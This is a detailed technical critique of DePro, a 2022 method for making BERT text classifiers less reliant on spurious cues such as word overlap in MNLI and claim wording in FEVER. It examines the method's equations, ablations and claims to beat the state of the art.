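# "Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant": Shihan Dou's 2022 method against spurious correlations in text, and its link to Dou's reward-model research

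## Spurious correlations in language tasks and the remedies available in 2022

DePro is a method for training language models to classify text without relying on superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer in their training data. Shihan Dou, Rui Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*. Dou and Zheng contributed equally, and most of the eight authors worked at Fudan University in Shanghai. They posted a preprint in February 2022 and published the paper that October at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, which met in Gyeongju, South Korea. They claim that a classifier handles unfamiliar text better if training removes the statistical dependence between its internal features and then strengthens the features relevant to the task, and that this combination beats most earlier methods.

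The link between such a cue and the right answer is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. Many papers call this dataset bias. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, defined it formally. Here b(x) is the cue in an input x, y is the label, and p and q are probabilities in the training and test data. The cue may be equally common in both, so that p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), but the label that goes with it changes, so that p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). By this definition, a word such as "not" is a problem only when its relationship to the label changes. Test data that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and test data in which the old cues no longer predict the label are called out-of-distribution. Debiasing means training a model to rely less on such cues.

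### Two tasks and a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one example from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". In fact verification, a model predicts whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. In an example from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai".

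Both tasks concern the relation between two texts, but a model can often guess the label without working out that relation. In MNLI, the dataset that Williams and colleagues built, the label is usually entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that go against it. In *Kernel-Whitening*, a follow-up from the same group as DePro, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) plotted the share of entailment in MNLI against word overlap and found that the two rise together.

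The premise "The pilot thanked the nurse" and the hypothesis "The nurse thanked the pilot" contain the same words, but the premise doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true. A model that has learned the overlap rule still answers "entailment". Training on MNLI does little to correct this, because 133 of the 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can handle those cases by learning a second shortcut for negation.

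Such patterns come largely from the way people write examples for a dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that crowd workers tend to write contradictions by negating something, neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailments by making a word more general ("animal" for "dog"). Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that never saw the premise still did well on model-written inference data.

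### What the benchmarks measure

MNLI contains about 433,000 pairs of premises and hypotheses. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, fiction and travel guides. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the majority determined the final label. Half the genres appear only in the development and test data, but their hypotheses were written in much the same way. A high MNLI score therefore shows that a model can handle pairs produced this way, but not whether it reads them or relies on shortcuts. The test labels are not public, so Dou and colleagues tested on the official development set and set aside a tenth of the training data for tuning.

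FEVER plays the same role for fact verification. To create its 185,445 claims, annotators turned sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages into short claims, then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and picked out the evidence. The full task includes finding that evidence, but debiasing researchers usually supply it and score only the label.

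The remaining four test sets are designed to remove the shortcuts. To build MNLI-hard, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, which got about 53% of MNLI right, and kept the test examples it got wrong. A high score means that a model does more than exploit the cues this one classifier learned, which is a fairly weak guarantee. As they note, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. The selection also doesn't address word overlap.

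HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models rely on word overlap when judging if a premise entails a hypothesis. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. It may rearrange them, copy an unbroken stretch (premise "The doctor near the actor danced", hypothesis "The actor danced") or copy a complete clause (premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran", hypothesis "The artist slept"). McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Half the pairs are entailments, so a model scores 50% whether it guesses at random or always answers "entailment". The four models in the original study answered "entailment" almost every time. Linguists who took the test scored 97%.

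A high HANS score shows that a model no longer relies on the overlap shortcut for these constructions, though it is weaker evidence if the model was trained on them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most models did very well on HANS, but BERT (the pretrained language model that most of this research starts from) could still fail completely on a construction left out of the added pairs.

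FEVER Symmetric addresses wording in the claim that reveals the label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with a third for guessing. Phrases such as "did not" predict "refuted" whatever the evidence. To remove this shortcut, they wrote a second claim-evidence pair for each original. In one original pair, the claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence calls him an English actor and director. The new pair changes "English" to "American" in both texts. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates two more, both refuted. Each claim then appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than 50%. To score well, a model has to compare the claim with the evidence, even where the evidence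 contradicts what it learned about Tim Roth in pretraining.

Version 1 has 956 pairs, expanded from 239 originals. For version 2, Schuster and colleagues added new cases and split the data into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs, so that researchers could tune their settings without using the test pairs. Both versions are small enough that chance in the choice of examples can change a score by a point or two.

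### Remedies before DePro

Most debiasing methods of the time relied on a bias-only model, a limited model that learns the superficial cues so that training can steer the main model away from them. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) built one for HANS from a few measures of word overlap, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For FEVER, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) used a model that sees only the claim. An example counts as biased if the bias-only model gets it right with confidence, because the cue alone was enough to predict the label.

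Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right label. When b is 0.9, the example counts for a tenth of its normal weight. The method needs some examples without the cue, so that training can give them relatively more weight. In one of Clark and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the bias-only model assigned a probability of about 0.5 to nearly every right label, so the weights were almost equal and reweighting helped little.

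Product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give each label, then rescales the products to sum to one. Training minimises the loss of this combined prediction but adjusts only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. Suppose there are two labels, and the bias-only model gives the right one 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the right label and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the wrong one. Dividing by their sum gives a combined prediction of 0.9 for the right label.

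The main model learns from the example through the gradient on its logit, the raw score behind its probability for the right label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of that gradient is one minus the combined prediction, here 0.1. An uninformative bias-only model, with 0.5 for each label, would leave both the combined prediction and the gradient at 0.5, so the helpful cue cuts the gradient to a fifth. If the cue misleads and the bias-only model gives the right label only 0.1, the gradient grows to 0.9. He and colleagues showed that a perfect bias-only model leaves a gradient of zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. When the cue helps and the main model is undecided, reweighting gives an even smaller gradient, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

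Multiplying the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's makes sense if the cue and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. When Clark and colleagues built data that violate this assumption, the main model learned to counteract the cue instead of ignoring it. In their variant, learned-mixin, the main model sets the bias-only model's weight for each example, and an added penalty keeps that weight from falling to zero. They had to tune the penalty's strength on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

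*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) proposed confidence regularization, which changes the training targets and leaves the example weights alone. A teacher model first trains in the ordinary way. Its probabilities, raised to the power 1 − b and rescaled, become the main model's targets. With two labels, if the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.95 and b is 0.9, the target for that label drops to about 0.57. The main model still trains on the example, but towards a less confident prediction.

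These methods all assume that someone has already identified the cue. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) dropped that assumption in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, based on an experiment with a planted cue. They appended a digit to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI, usually one that encoded the right label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right digit and almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one. Because models learn shortcuts first, a copy of the main model trained on only a small sample of the data can serve as the bias-only model. Victor Sanh and colleagues got a similar effect in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) with TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT. However, a weak model flags more examples. Utama and colleagues expected this to shrink the effective training data further, so they gradually restored the flagged examples during training.

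### The case against these methods

Dou and colleagues object that methods like those of Clark and He require prior knowledge of the spurious cue and so transfer badly to new datasets. They are right, and Utama and colleagues had already made the same complaint. MNLI and FEVER are unusually well studied, whereas a new dataset comes with no list of its shortcuts.

Dou and colleagues object that methods using a weak model to find the bias are complicated to train and not end-to-end. In the method of Utama and colleagues, for instance, the weak model must be trained before the main model's training can start. But some work published before February 2022 had already avoided this. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues derived the bias model from the main model's shallow layers and trained both at once. Dou and colleagues do not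 cite that work. An extra training stage is inconvenient, but it is not evidence that the finished model generalizes worse.

Their more important argument is that down-weighting makes the model learn less from the useful information in biased examples. A pair that turns "dog" into "animal" may be easy to guess from its wording, but a model can still learn from it that dogs are animals. Down-weighting shrinks the loss of the whole example, so in the worked case above, the cut to a fifth applies to this useful information as much as to the cue.

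Dou and colleagues credit this point to a 2021 paper on visual question answering, but it is older. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that discarding easy examples could keep a model from learning real inference phenomena, and Clark and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their own methods effectively reduce the training data. Confidence regularization was meant to fix this problem but did so only partly. On a dataset of paraphrased questions, the bias-only model was right with more than 0.8 confidence on 53% of the training examples, and most targets were nearly flat. Utama and colleagues suspected that these targets gave the model too little to learn from.

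It is harder to say how much useful content is lost in debiasing. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues traced the in-distribution losses of a product of experts on MNLI largely to the down-weighted examples. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, the lost accuracy returned, but so did the failures on HANS. The main model may have missed useful content, or it may only have stopped using a cue that raises accuracy on MNLI, which is the purpose of debiasing. He and colleagues expected both effects, and the experiment cannot separate them.

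Clark and colleagues suspected that a better remedy would have to look inside the model and regulate how it solves individual examples. DePro goes in that direction. It uses no bias-only model and instead decorrelates, then purifies, the coordinates of BERT's sentence representation. It still weights every training example, but it chooses the weights to reduce dependence between features, regardless of how easy the example is to guess.

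## How DePro decorrelates and purifies features

BERT takes the premise and hypothesis (or the claim and evidence) as one sequence that starts with a special marker. DePro uses the marker's vector in BERT's final layer as the sentence representation, and a classifier predicts the label from it. Dou and colleagues used BERT-base, where this vector has 768 coordinates, each of which is a feature. Decorrelation gives the training examples weights that should make these features statistically independent. Purification makes the representation depend more on the words that matter most for the prediction.

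Making features independent should help against shortcuts, which work only because an irrelevant feature tends to occur with a relevant one. If high word overlap were equally common with and without entailment, a classifier would gain nothing from using overlap to predict entailment.

### Measuring dependence

Covariance, the usual measure of how two variables move together, measures only linear dependence. Let A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let B = A². A determines B completely, but their covariance is 0 because the positive and negative values of A cancel out. Replacing A with cos(πA), which takes the values −1, 1 and −1, makes the dependence show up in the covariance. The mean of cos(πA) is −1/3, the mean of B is 2/3 and the mean of their product is −2/3, so the covariance is −2/3 − (−1/3 × 2/3) = −4/9.

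Nobody knows in advance which cosine will do this for a given pair of features, so DePro draws several at random. These are random Fourier features, a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Each is a function of the form (equation 2 in the paper)

h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ),

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. In its best settings, DePro uses two or four cosines per feature. It applies one set, u, to feature A and another, v, to feature B, then computes the covariance of every cosine in u with every cosine in v (equation 5):

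Σ_AB = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ (u(Aᵢ) − ū)ᵀ (v(Bᵢ) − v̄).

Here n is the number of examples, i indexes them, and the bars mark averages. With four cosines per feature, the result is a 4 × 4 matrix. Its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its 16 squared entries, measures the dependence between A and B.

This is a less computationally demanding substitute for the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which in effect checks the covariances of infinitely many functions at once. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent, but it requires a lot of computation on large batches. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) used random cosines instead in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. DePro's decorrelation step closely follows their image-classification method, StableNet. They considered five cosines per feature enough in practice.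 With two or four, a norm near zero suggests independence but doesn't guarantee it.

The cosines in the mapping make some of the nonlinear dependence between features measurable, and the weights then have to reduce it. Dou and colleagues write that only linear dependencies remain after the mapping, which is too strong because the mapping itself doesn't remove any dependence.

### Choosing the weights

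Every training example i has a weight wᵢ. The weights can't be negative, and they average 1. DePro multiplies each example's cosine values by its weight and computes the covariance again (equation 9):

Σ_AB;w = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ (wᵢu(Aᵢ) − m_u)ᵀ (wᵢv(Bᵢ) − m_v),

where m_u and m_v are the averages of the weighted values. It then looks for the weights that minimise the squared norm of this matrix, summed over all pairs of features (equation 10). Meanwhile, BERT and the classifier train on the weighted cross-entropy loss (equation 11):

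minimise Σᵢ wᵢ L(c(f(Xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where f is BERT, c is the classifier, L is the cross-entropy and yᵢ is the label of example Xᵢ. BERT's features change as it learns, so the weights have to keep changing too.

Dou and colleagues call this "weighted re-sampling", although the equations only reweight the loss. BERT's loss contains no penalty for dependent features, so at best the features become independent only in the weighted data. Zhang and colleagues chose this design for StableNet because methods that decorrelate the features themselves also change their meaning.

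### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs and two binary features, "high overlap" and "true entailment". The features agree in 80 pairs.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| High overlap, no entailment | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Low overlap, entailment | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Low overlap, no entailment | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |

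In the weighted data, half of the high-overlap pairs are entailments, and so are half of the low-overlap pairs. Overlap no longer predicts anything.

The pairs that fit the shortcut now count for a quarter as much as the others, which is the down-weighting that Dou and colleagues criticize in earlier methods. In this example, it matches Clark and colleagues' reweighting exactly. A bias-only model that knows only the overlap would give the right label a probability b of 0.8 in the large groups and 0.2 in the small ones, so the weights 1 − b would be 0.2 and 0.8, the same one-to-four ratio. Both methods therefore equally reduce what a model could learn from the other features of those 80 pairs. DePro's advantage is that nobody has to identify the cue first.

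Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about as precise an estimate. Here it is 64 out of 100. If each small group had only one pair, which went against the shortcut, and each large group had 49, the two pairs in the small groups would each need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8.

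If there are no counterexamples, the only weights that bring the covariance to zero give zero weight to one of the two remaining groups, which removes every example of one label. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021), which provides the theory behind the approach, excludes this case by assuming that every combination of feature values has a positive probability. MNLI contains some counterexamples to the overlap rule, though few, and DePro depends on them as much as ordinary reweighting does.

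### The squared weight in equation 9

At the table's weights of 0.625 and 2.5, equation 9 as printed gives a covariance of about −0.095, when it should give 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, this calculation uses the two binary features themselves in place of their cosines. The unweighted covariance is about 0.152.

This happens because the equation multiplies each feature by the weight, so their product contains the weight squared. The 40 pairs with both features then contribute 40 × 0.625² = 15.625 to the sum of products, instead of the correct 40 × 0.625 = 25. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 from 15.625 and dividing by 99 gives −0.095.

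Yet Dou and colleagues' own derivation gives 0.625 and 2.5 as the right weights. Their equation 6 divides the probability a combination would have under independence by its actual probability, giving 0.25/0.4 for the large groups and 0.25/0.1 for the small ones. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, proved that weights of this form remove the covariance as the dataset grows. The formula in the 2020 paper uses the weight once in the product and gives exactly 0 in this example.

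DePro took the square from StableNet, whose equation has the same form. Zhang and colleagues, who developed StableNet, were inspired by Kuang and colleagues, so the change was introduced between those two papers. Neither Zhang's team nor Dou's explains it.

In the example, if pairs in groups of the same size share a weight, equation 9 reaches zero at weights of about 0.79 and 1.84. The true covariance is then still 0.066, so the weights have removed only a little over half of the dependence. With several cosines per feature, equation 9 no longer has this zero. A cosine with ω close to 0 is almost constant, and for two constant functions equation 9 reduces to a multiple of the variance of the weights. Minimising it therefore pulls the weights towards equality, however dependent the features are.

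That pull may help. Kuang and colleagues deliberately added a penalty on uneven weights because many weightings can remove the covariance. Equation 9 contains a similar penalty, but it is unstated and nobody has set its strength. StableNet still worked well. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 79.7% in a test with unbalanced training data, compared with 72.9% for the same network without the method. The square therefore doesn't prove that DePro fails, but minimising equation 9 as printed is not the same as making features independent.

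### Too many pairs and no labels

A vector of 768 features has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 pairs. With four cosines per feature, each pair has 16 covariances, which makes about 4.7 million in total. A training batch has 32 examples, so there are only 32 weights. In a sample that small, two independent features typically have a correlation of around 0.18, positive or negative, by chance. Much of the correlation that the weights correct within a single batch is therefore probably noise.

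StableNet reduces this problem by storing features and weights from earlier batches and combining them with the current batch. When Zhang and colleagues turned the storage off, the results varied noticeably more. Dou and colleagues write only that they use each mini-batch to update the global weights repeatedly, so it is unclear whether they stored earlier features. More data would help either way, but perhaps not enough. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) points out that the decorrelation loss of Kuang and colleagues is hard to bring near zero unless there are far more examples than features.

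A deeper problem is that equation 10 doesn't use the label to distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, so its objective is to decorrelate every feature from every other. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative solution. In their running example, most dogs in the training photos are in water. The aim is to separate "dog" from "water", but the objective also separates "muzzle" from "tail", which belong together. To do that, the weights have to favour unusual photos that show one without the other. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* also notes that strong correlations among the useful features shrink the effective sample size more than necessary.

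Ignoring the label can also leave a shortcut in place. In the worked example, the weights removed the correlation between overlap and the label only because "true entailment" was one of the features. If BERT has so far learned to represent overlap but not entailment, Equation 10 has no relevant feature to decorrelate overlap from, and overlap remains a good predictor of the label. This is a realistic scenario, since Utama and colleagues found that BERT learns shortcuts first.

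The coordinates of BERT's vector may also be the wrong units to decorrelate. Kuang and colleagues assume that each feature is either stable, meaning that it affects the outcome in the same way everywhere, or unstable. That is plausible for the columns of a table, but a single BERT coordinate can mix word overlap with entailment, and making it independent of the other coordinates does not separate them.

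### Purification

Even perfect decorrelation would leave the irrelevant features in the representation. Dou and colleagues argue that these features could still confuse the model, so they add a second step that operates on tokens, the words and word pieces BERT takes as input.

DePro computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's vector Tⁱ from BERT's embedding layer (equation 12). The longer the gradient, the more a small change to the vector can change the loss. DePro ranks the tokens by gradient length and drops the lowest 30% or 40%, depending on the test set. Dou and colleagues expect the dropped tokens to be mostly stop words (such as "the") and punctuation.

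DePro then raises the mutual information between each remaining token and the sentence representation Z, so that Z contains more information about those tokens (equation 13). Mutual information is intractable to compute for vectors of this size, so DePro maximises a lower bound called InfoNCE. A small network scores how well a token fits a sentence representation, and the bound rises when the right token scores higher than a set of wrong ones. For example, if the right token scores 2 and three wrong ones score 0, the right token's share after exponentiating the scores is e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71. If its score rises to 4, its share rises to 0.95. Training adjusts BERT's representations so that the network can produce such scores.

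The full objective for BERT and the classifier is (equation 14)

minimise Σᵢ ( wᵢ L(c(f(Xᵢ)), yᵢ) − α Σⱼ Î(Tᵢʲ; Zᵢ) ),

where Î is the InfoNCE estimate, j runs over the tokens that DePro kept, and α is 0.0001. The weight wᵢ multiplies only the classification loss. Dou and colleagues describe purification as acting on decorrelated features, but the features are decorrelated only in the weighted data, and the purification term ignores the weights. The two steps influence each other only indirectly, through the BERT model that they share.

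Most of this step comes from *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a training method designed to protect language models against adversarial attacks, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym to change the prediction. InfoBERT also ranks tokens by gradient and uses InfoNCE to align the selected ones with the sentence representation. For natural language inference, Wang and colleagues discarded the lowest-ranked half of the tokens as uninformative. DePro keeps the highest tenth, which they discarded as fragile because an attacker can exploit words with a very large influence on the loss.

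DePro leaves out InfoBERT's separate term that limits how much information each token's vector carries over from the input. Dou and colleagues say that purification compresses the useless features, but equation 13 only rewards information about the useful ones. The compression could come from the negative examples in InfoNCE if these are the discarded tokens, as in InfoBERT, but Dou and colleagues do not specify which tokens they use as negatives.

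### Shortcut words can have large gradients

A large gradient shows that the current model is sensitive to a word. Purification assumes that such a word is relevant to the task, but a model that relies on a shortcut is also sensitive to the shortcut.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested how well such rankings expose shortcuts. They took datasets of film reviews and online comments and added examples in which artificial tokens determined the label. A BERT model trained on the modified data got nearly 100% of test examples with these tokens right, while one trained on the original data got 50%, so the first model had clearly learned the shortcut. Ranking the tokens by the length of their gradients put the artificial ones at the top almost every time. Bastings and colleagues used the gradient of the model's output and DePro uses that of the loss,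 but both produce the same ranking with the two labels used here. This ranking helps people find shortcuts, but in DePro it would keep the artificial tokens and tie the sentence representation more closely to them.

Natural shortcuts are a less clear case, but the evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) listed the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label, then used a related gradient method to find the words that mattered most to a BERT-based model. On MNLI, the top word was on the list in 25.3% of examples, and the share rose to 66.0% for the top three words. On FEVER, the shares were 10.8% and 31.4%. The list consists largely of negations, numbers, stop words and punctuation, and Dou and colleagues expected stop words and punctuation to rank at the bottom. DePro's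 ranking may differ because Du and colleagues traced influence only through the classifier on top of BERT, but words like "not" are unlikely to fall regularly into the bottom third.

Word overlap is a different problem because it isn't located in any one token. In "The pilot thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot", purification would probably drop "the" and keep "pilot", "thanked" and "nurse", the words whose repetition makes up the shortcut. The answer depends on word order. BERT's embeddings encode each token's position, but nothing in the purification term favours using that information.

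## What the experiments show

Dou and colleagues tested DePro on uncased BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, with all text in lower case. They averaged the results over five random seeds and compared them with eight earlier debiasing methods. Of the eight, MoCaD did best on HANS and both versions of FEVER Symmetric. Xiong, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021). MoCaD extends product of experts and similar methods by adjusting the bias-only model's probabilities before that model guides the training, so that labels given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

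The table gives accuracy in per cent. MNLI and FEVER are the in-distribution tests, and the last two rows each show DePro with one step removed.

| Model | HANS | MNLI-hard | Symmetric v2 | Symmetric v1 | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| MoCaD | 70.0 | – | 69.0 | 65.7 | 81.5 | 87.4 |
| DePro | 70.3 | 77.8 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
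| Decorrelation only | 68.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| Purification only | 63.2 | 76.8 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 84.7 | 85.9 |

DePro beats plain BERT on all four out-of-distribution sets, by 9.2 points on HANS, 1.9 on MNLI-hard, 10.0 on Symmetric v1 and 6.0 on Symmetric v2. On HANS, where random guessing scores 50% and people score 97%, this gain closes about a quarter of the gap between BERT and people.

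DePro loses 1.1 points on MNLI and 0.9 on FEVER. Dou and colleagues write that this loss is not significant compared with other methods. That is generous, since six of the eight comparison methods score higher than DePro on MNLI, as do six of the seven tested on FEVER. MoCaD scores lower than DePro on MNLI but much higher on FEVER.

### Do the two steps reinforce each other?

Dou and colleagues claim a synergistic effect: features are easier to purify once they are decorrelated. If so, the two steps together should gain more than the sum of what each gains alone. On the out-of-distribution sets, they gain less. The gains over BERT, in points, are:

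| Test set | Purification alone | Decorrelation alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-hard | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| HANS | 2.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Symmetric v1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Symmetric v2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

Adding up points may be too strict a test, because points are harder to gain when fewer errors remain. Comparing the share of errors each step removes is fairer. On HANS, purification alone removes 5.4% of BERT's errors and decorrelation alone removes 19.5%. If purification also removed 5.4% of the errors left after decorrelation, accuracy would be 70.4%. DePro scored 70.3%, about what two unrelated improvements would give. On the other three sets, DePro scored 0.2 to 0.9 points below this kind of prediction.

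The shortfalls are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the steps interfere with each other. But the claim of synergy has no support on the tests that matter most for it. Combining the steps beats the sum of their separate effects only in-distribution, where it lowers the score by 0.2 points less than expected on MNLI and 0.4 points less on FEVER.

Decorrelation accounts for 83% of the full gain on HANS and 91% on Symmetric v1. Purification is the only entry in the first table that improves on BERT on every test set, including the in-distribution ones. In principle, purification could tie the sentence representation more closely to shortcut words, but any such harm here was smaller than the benefit.

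### What happens to the features

To justify using random cosines, Dou and colleagues replaced them with a β-VAE. This network learns to compress its input into a set of variables and reconstruct the input from them, with a penalty that favours independent variables. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.3% on HANS and from 69.2% to 65.9% on Symmetric v2, where the β-VAE version scored only 0.7 points above purification alone. Accuracy also fell by 0.5 points on MNLI and 0.9 on FEVER.

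Dou and colleagues attribute the drop to compression, which discards information that the classifier needs. That is plausible, but they don't report the value of β, which sets the strength of the penalty. A poorly chosen β could have produced the same drop.

Dou and colleagues also tracked the average cross-covariance between features during training. It fell with DePro and barely changed with ordinary BERT. DePro chooses its weights to minimise this quantity, so the fall mainly confirms that the optimisation works. It doesn't prove that the features are independent, because a few random cosines can miss some kinds of dependence and the squared weight in equation 9 distorts the measure. The average also covers nearly 300,000 pairs of features, so it can't show whether the shortcut is among the things that became less correlated. They don't say whether the plotted values include the weights.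 If they do, the curve could fall without any change in BERT's own features.

A more direct test is to check whether the finished representation still contains the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, froze debiased models and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on their sentence representations. In one task, the probe had to detect whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. This was true of half the examples, so guessing would score 50%.

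The probe was right 88.8% of the time with ordinary BERT trained on MNLI, and 90.9% to 93.6% of the time with the debiased models. The debiased model with the highest probe accuracy also did best on the HANS pairs where shuffled words suggest the wrong answer, getting 75.3% of them right compared with 38.9% for ordinary BERT. When Mendelson and Belinkov made one of the methods debias more strongly, the shortcut became even easier to detect. The debiased models apparently still represented overlap but had learned to handle it differently.

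All the methods in that study used a bias-only model, so the result may not carry over to DePro. A successful probe of DePro would count against the claim that purification compresses useless features, which Dou and colleagues did not test with a probe. It would not show that decorrelation had failed, because decorrelation only tries to make overlap independent of the other features.

Training can remove some of the shortcut. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to give similar representations to examples with the same label but dissimilar features in a bias-only model, and different representations to examples with similar features in that model but different labels. The probe's accuracy on overlap fell only from 88.8% to 85.4%, so overlap was still easy to detect. The model scored 68.3% on HANS.

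### The claim to the state of the art

Dou and colleagues conclude that DePro outperforms the state-of-the-art methods. It leads MoCaD by 0.3 points on HANS and 0.2 on Symmetric v2, but trails it by 0.5 on Symmetric v1. Symmetric v2 has 712 test pairs, so a lead of 0.2 points amounts to one or two pairs.

Even this lead depends on which version of MoCaD DePro is compared with. Xiong and colleagues tested eight, combining two ways of adjusting the probabilities with four debiasing methods. The numbers in DePro's table match two of these, one for MNLI and one for FEVER, both built on the method of He and colleagues. A third version, built on Clark and colleagues' product of experts, scored 70.7% on HANS, 65.9% on Symmetric v1 and 69.1% on Symmetric v2. DePro scores lower than that version on HANS and Symmetric v1 and leads by 0.1 points on Symmetric v2.

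The comparison is unfair to DePro in one respect. Dou and colleagues list MoCaD among the methods that need no prior knowledge of the shortcut, which is true of the HANS result they quote but not of the FEVER result. For FEVER, Xiong and colleagues used a bias-only model that takes only the claim as input, so they relied on knowing that the shortcut was in the claim. DePro came within half a point of MoCaD on Symmetric v1 without that knowledge.

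On MNLI-hard, DePro leads the best comparison method by 0.2 points, but the table has no MoCaD score for that subset. Xiong and colleagues tested eight versions of MoCaD on a hard subset built the same way, and these scored between 78.6% and 80.3%, compared with 76.8% for BERT. MoCaD had an advantage because it used a bias-only model trained on hypotheses alone, which is the cue this subset targets.

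DePro's table also omits Ghaddar and colleagues' 2021 end-to-end method. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) lists that method at 71.2% on HANS, 0.9 points above DePro. Elsewhere in their paper, Dou and colleagues make the more accurate claim that DePro beats "the majority of" state-of-the-art approaches.

### Variation between seeds

Dou and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds because, they note, results vary a lot between seeds, but they don't report the spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how large that spread can be. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs whose hypotheses rearrange words from the premise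 without following from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that only swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

Scores on those pairs vary more than on any other part of HANS, and the overall score is steadier. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained BERT ten times and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the whole of HANS, compared with 0.24 on MNLI. They traced almost all of the variation on HANS to the templates used to generate it. A model tends to get all the pairs from one template right or wrong together, so the 30,000 pairs provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent pairs would.

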